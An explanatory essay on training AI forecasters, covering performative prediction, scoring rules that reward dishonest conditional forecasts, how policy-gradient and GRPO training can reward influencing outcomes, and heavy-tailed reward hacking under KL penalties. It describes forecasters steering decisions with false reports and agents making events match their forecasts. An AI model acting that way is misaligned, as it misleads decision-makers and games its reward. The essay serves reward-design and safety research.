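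This is not a peculiarity of these two scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score there are cases where the only self-consistent report is not the best one. If the influence varies smoothly and its form is drawn at random under mild conditions, the best report is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at the edge of the range. For a yes-or-no event, write $f(p)$ for the probability that a report of $p$ produces and $G(p)$ for the average reward of an honest report when the true probability is $p$. Setting the slope of the average reward to zero gives

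$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The error grows with the forecaster's influence, $f'(p)$, and with $G'(p)$, the gain from making the event more predictable. It shrinks as $G''(p)$, the weight on accuracy, rises. Under the Brier score the right-hand side is $f'(p)(p-\tfrac12)$, so for a given influence the error is largest for very likely and very unlikely events. If the influence is 0.1 instead of 0.5 and the self-consistent report is 60%, the best report is 61.25%, about one point too high. If the self-consistent report is 90%, the best report is 95%, but the event's probability is then 90.5%.

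With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing $G$ so that its slope is small compared with its curvature. For $G(p)=e^{50p}$, the ratio is 1/50, and the best report in the first example falls to 0.62, where the event's probability is 0.61. But the weight on accuracy is then about 72 billion times as large at 0.75 as at 0.25, so a model would learn almost nothing about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this weight varies enormously in every score that guarantees such a small error. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn influence, the best report under the Brier score averaged a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true distribution.

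Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and one always occurs without it, every forecast is wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by giving two probabilities, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct if the forecast affects the chance of an outbreak only through the policy.

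Ordinary proper scores can reward dishonest conditional forecasts. Suppose a charity will fund whichever of two projects is forecast as more likely to succeed, and their true chances of success are 60% and 10%. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the charity funds the better project and the forecaster's Brier score averages 0.24, where lower is better. If the forecaster reports 5% for the better project and 10% for the worse one, the charity funds the worse one and the score averages 0.09. The false 5% forecast is never scored, because the better project never runs.

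Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to combine a proper score with the decision-maker's own payoff, so that the forecaster scores higher when the decision is better. The other is to score an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution it produced, leaving out the variance. For example, if two separate towns get the same forecast $p$ and have independent outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ with the same probability, the average of $(p-Y_1)(p-Y_2)$ equals the squared error in the probability. In the first example, this average is lowest at a forecast of 0.6. This method is hard to apply because most events a forecaster is asked about happen only once. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead gives a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits.

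### Whether training rewards influence

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the training method matters as well as the score. Supervised learning differentiates the score with the outcome held fixed, so its average update moves the report towards $f(p)$, and the report stops at 0.6. A policy gradient estimates how the average reward depends on the report, including the report's effect on the outcome, so it moves the report towards 1.

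GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but its group baseline changes this result when all the rollouts share one outcome. For example, suppose two rollouts report 0.6 and 0.7, and one report is chosen at random to be published. If 0.7 is published, the event's probability becomes 0.65 and the two reports do equally well on average. If 0.6 is published, the probability becomes 0.60 and the report of 0.6 does better. Training therefore favours 0.6. If each report were scored separately on the outcome it produced, the average loss would be 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.23 for 0.7, so training would favour 0.7. Subtracting the group mean removes the benefit of a more predictable event because every rollout shares that benefit, whereas a baseline fixed before the outcome would preserve it.

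The protection does not cover agents that can influence the events they forecast. If one rollout raises the event's probability from 50% to 90% and reports 90%, it receives no penalty, while rollouts that still report 50% receive a penalty of 0.16. Han and colleagues' agents have little opportunity to influence events, because they search the web and answer questions about things like the next day's temperature in Dallas.

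Training on questions that have already resolved gives no direct reward for influence, because the outcome was settled before the model made its forecast. This is a safety advantage of historical data, but the trained model may still behave differently when people read its forecasts, and a team may reward influence indirectly. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that choosing training settings by total score in live use would favour systems that make events more predictable.

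Training on historical data also doesn't make the published forecast correct. Suppose the event in the first example happened 40% of the time before anyone published forecasts. The model learns to report 40%, and publishing that forecast raises the probability to 50%. After retraining on the new data, the model reports 50%, which raises the probability to 55%. With further rounds of retraining, both the report and the probability approach 60%.

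When several reports are self-consistent, the one that repeated retraining reaches depends on the starting point. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a bank run are self-consistent at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under their formula, retraining from 55% leads to 10%, and retraining from 65% leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the 90% forecast makes the bank more likely to fail.

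### Very large reward errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, trainers often use a KL penalty to limit reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. They find that the penalty's effectiveness depends on whether the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

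Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ under the original model. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on rewards above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Putting 0.001% on rewards above a million raises the average by at least as much, at a divergence of only 0.0003. A policy can therefore raise the average reward by any amount while staying as close to the original model as the trainer likes, and if the huge rewards come from errors, the true value may not rise at all. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10, however large the rewards the policy targets.

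Weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed error that averages zero at every true value but occurs only in outputs of middling value. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then selects middling outputs, because only they can have large errors.

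Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia-based model's rewards for 30,000 random texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts written by a language model. Starling's rewards for random texts were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best of these texts 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a divergence of 13.35. A better search might have found texts that Starling overrates more.

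Later work partly supports both the worry and the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on an ordinary learned reward had a win rate of 40.2% with a KL penalty and 7.2% without it. It also trains a reward model to give cautious estimates and argues that such a model needs no penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of tails, unlimited reward inflation can be prevented by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits extreme shifts more strictly. The proof limits the proxy reward but does not show that the true value improves.

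Most accuracy rewards can't fail in this way. Negative squared error, the negative Brier score and the log score for events all have a maximum of zero, so no forecast can earn an enormous reward. The log score for a continuous quantity is an exception, because a density can be arbitrarily high. Trading profit is another exception, because financial returns have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping these returns removes the incentive to take huge gains and losses into account. A strategy that earns $1 on 99% of days and loses $200 on the rest loses about $1 a day on average. If the trainer clips rewards to between −$10 and $10, the strategy appears to earn 89 cents a day.

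### Comparing the remedies

When the decision threshold is known, the most direct remedy is to weight the score towards that decision. In the flood example, a proper score that counts only thresholds between 1% and 5% penalises model A and not model B. But a model trained only on that score isn't rewarded for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 60% risk, so if a town also needs those forecasts, the reward should include a Brier term. Weighting doesn't address leaked outcomes or remove the incentive to influence events.

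The sum of several proper scores is also a proper score, and it can cover the needs of several users. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a similar idea for learned rewards, in which averaging the parameters of several reward models reduces the effect of their individual biases. That works because the models make different mistakes. Proper scores computed from the same outcomes are all affected by any mistakes in the data, so a leaked answer improves every one of them.

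Measures kept out of the reward can reveal problems that don't show up in any training score. On questions that were still open when the model answered, a team can record how many wrong decisions a forecast would cause, or how much information it adds beyond the market price. Such a measure becomes less useful if the team also uses it to choose between models. If 20 equally good checkpoints have Brier scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.003, the best one will look about 0.006 better than it is. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes this bias.

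Auditing a forecaster's reasoning can reveal problems that scoring its final number cannot, such as a copied market price or the use of an article published after the event. Lee and colleagues would also make the reasoning part of the reward, with a language model as judge, possibly trained on experts' comparisons. This brings back a learned judge, which scoring against real outcomes had made unnecessary. A forecaster could also avoid a penalty for mentioning the market price by copying the price without mentioning it.

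Lee and colleagues also suggest scoring the model on related subquestions, which still judges it against real outcomes. A model forecasting an election might also have to say whether a candidate will lead in the October polls. They would let the trainer write some subquestions with hindsight, choosing events that turned out to matter. That could leak information, since a question about an alliance between two parties is more likely to be asked if the alliance happened. Writing subquestions only from what was known on the forecast date avoids this.
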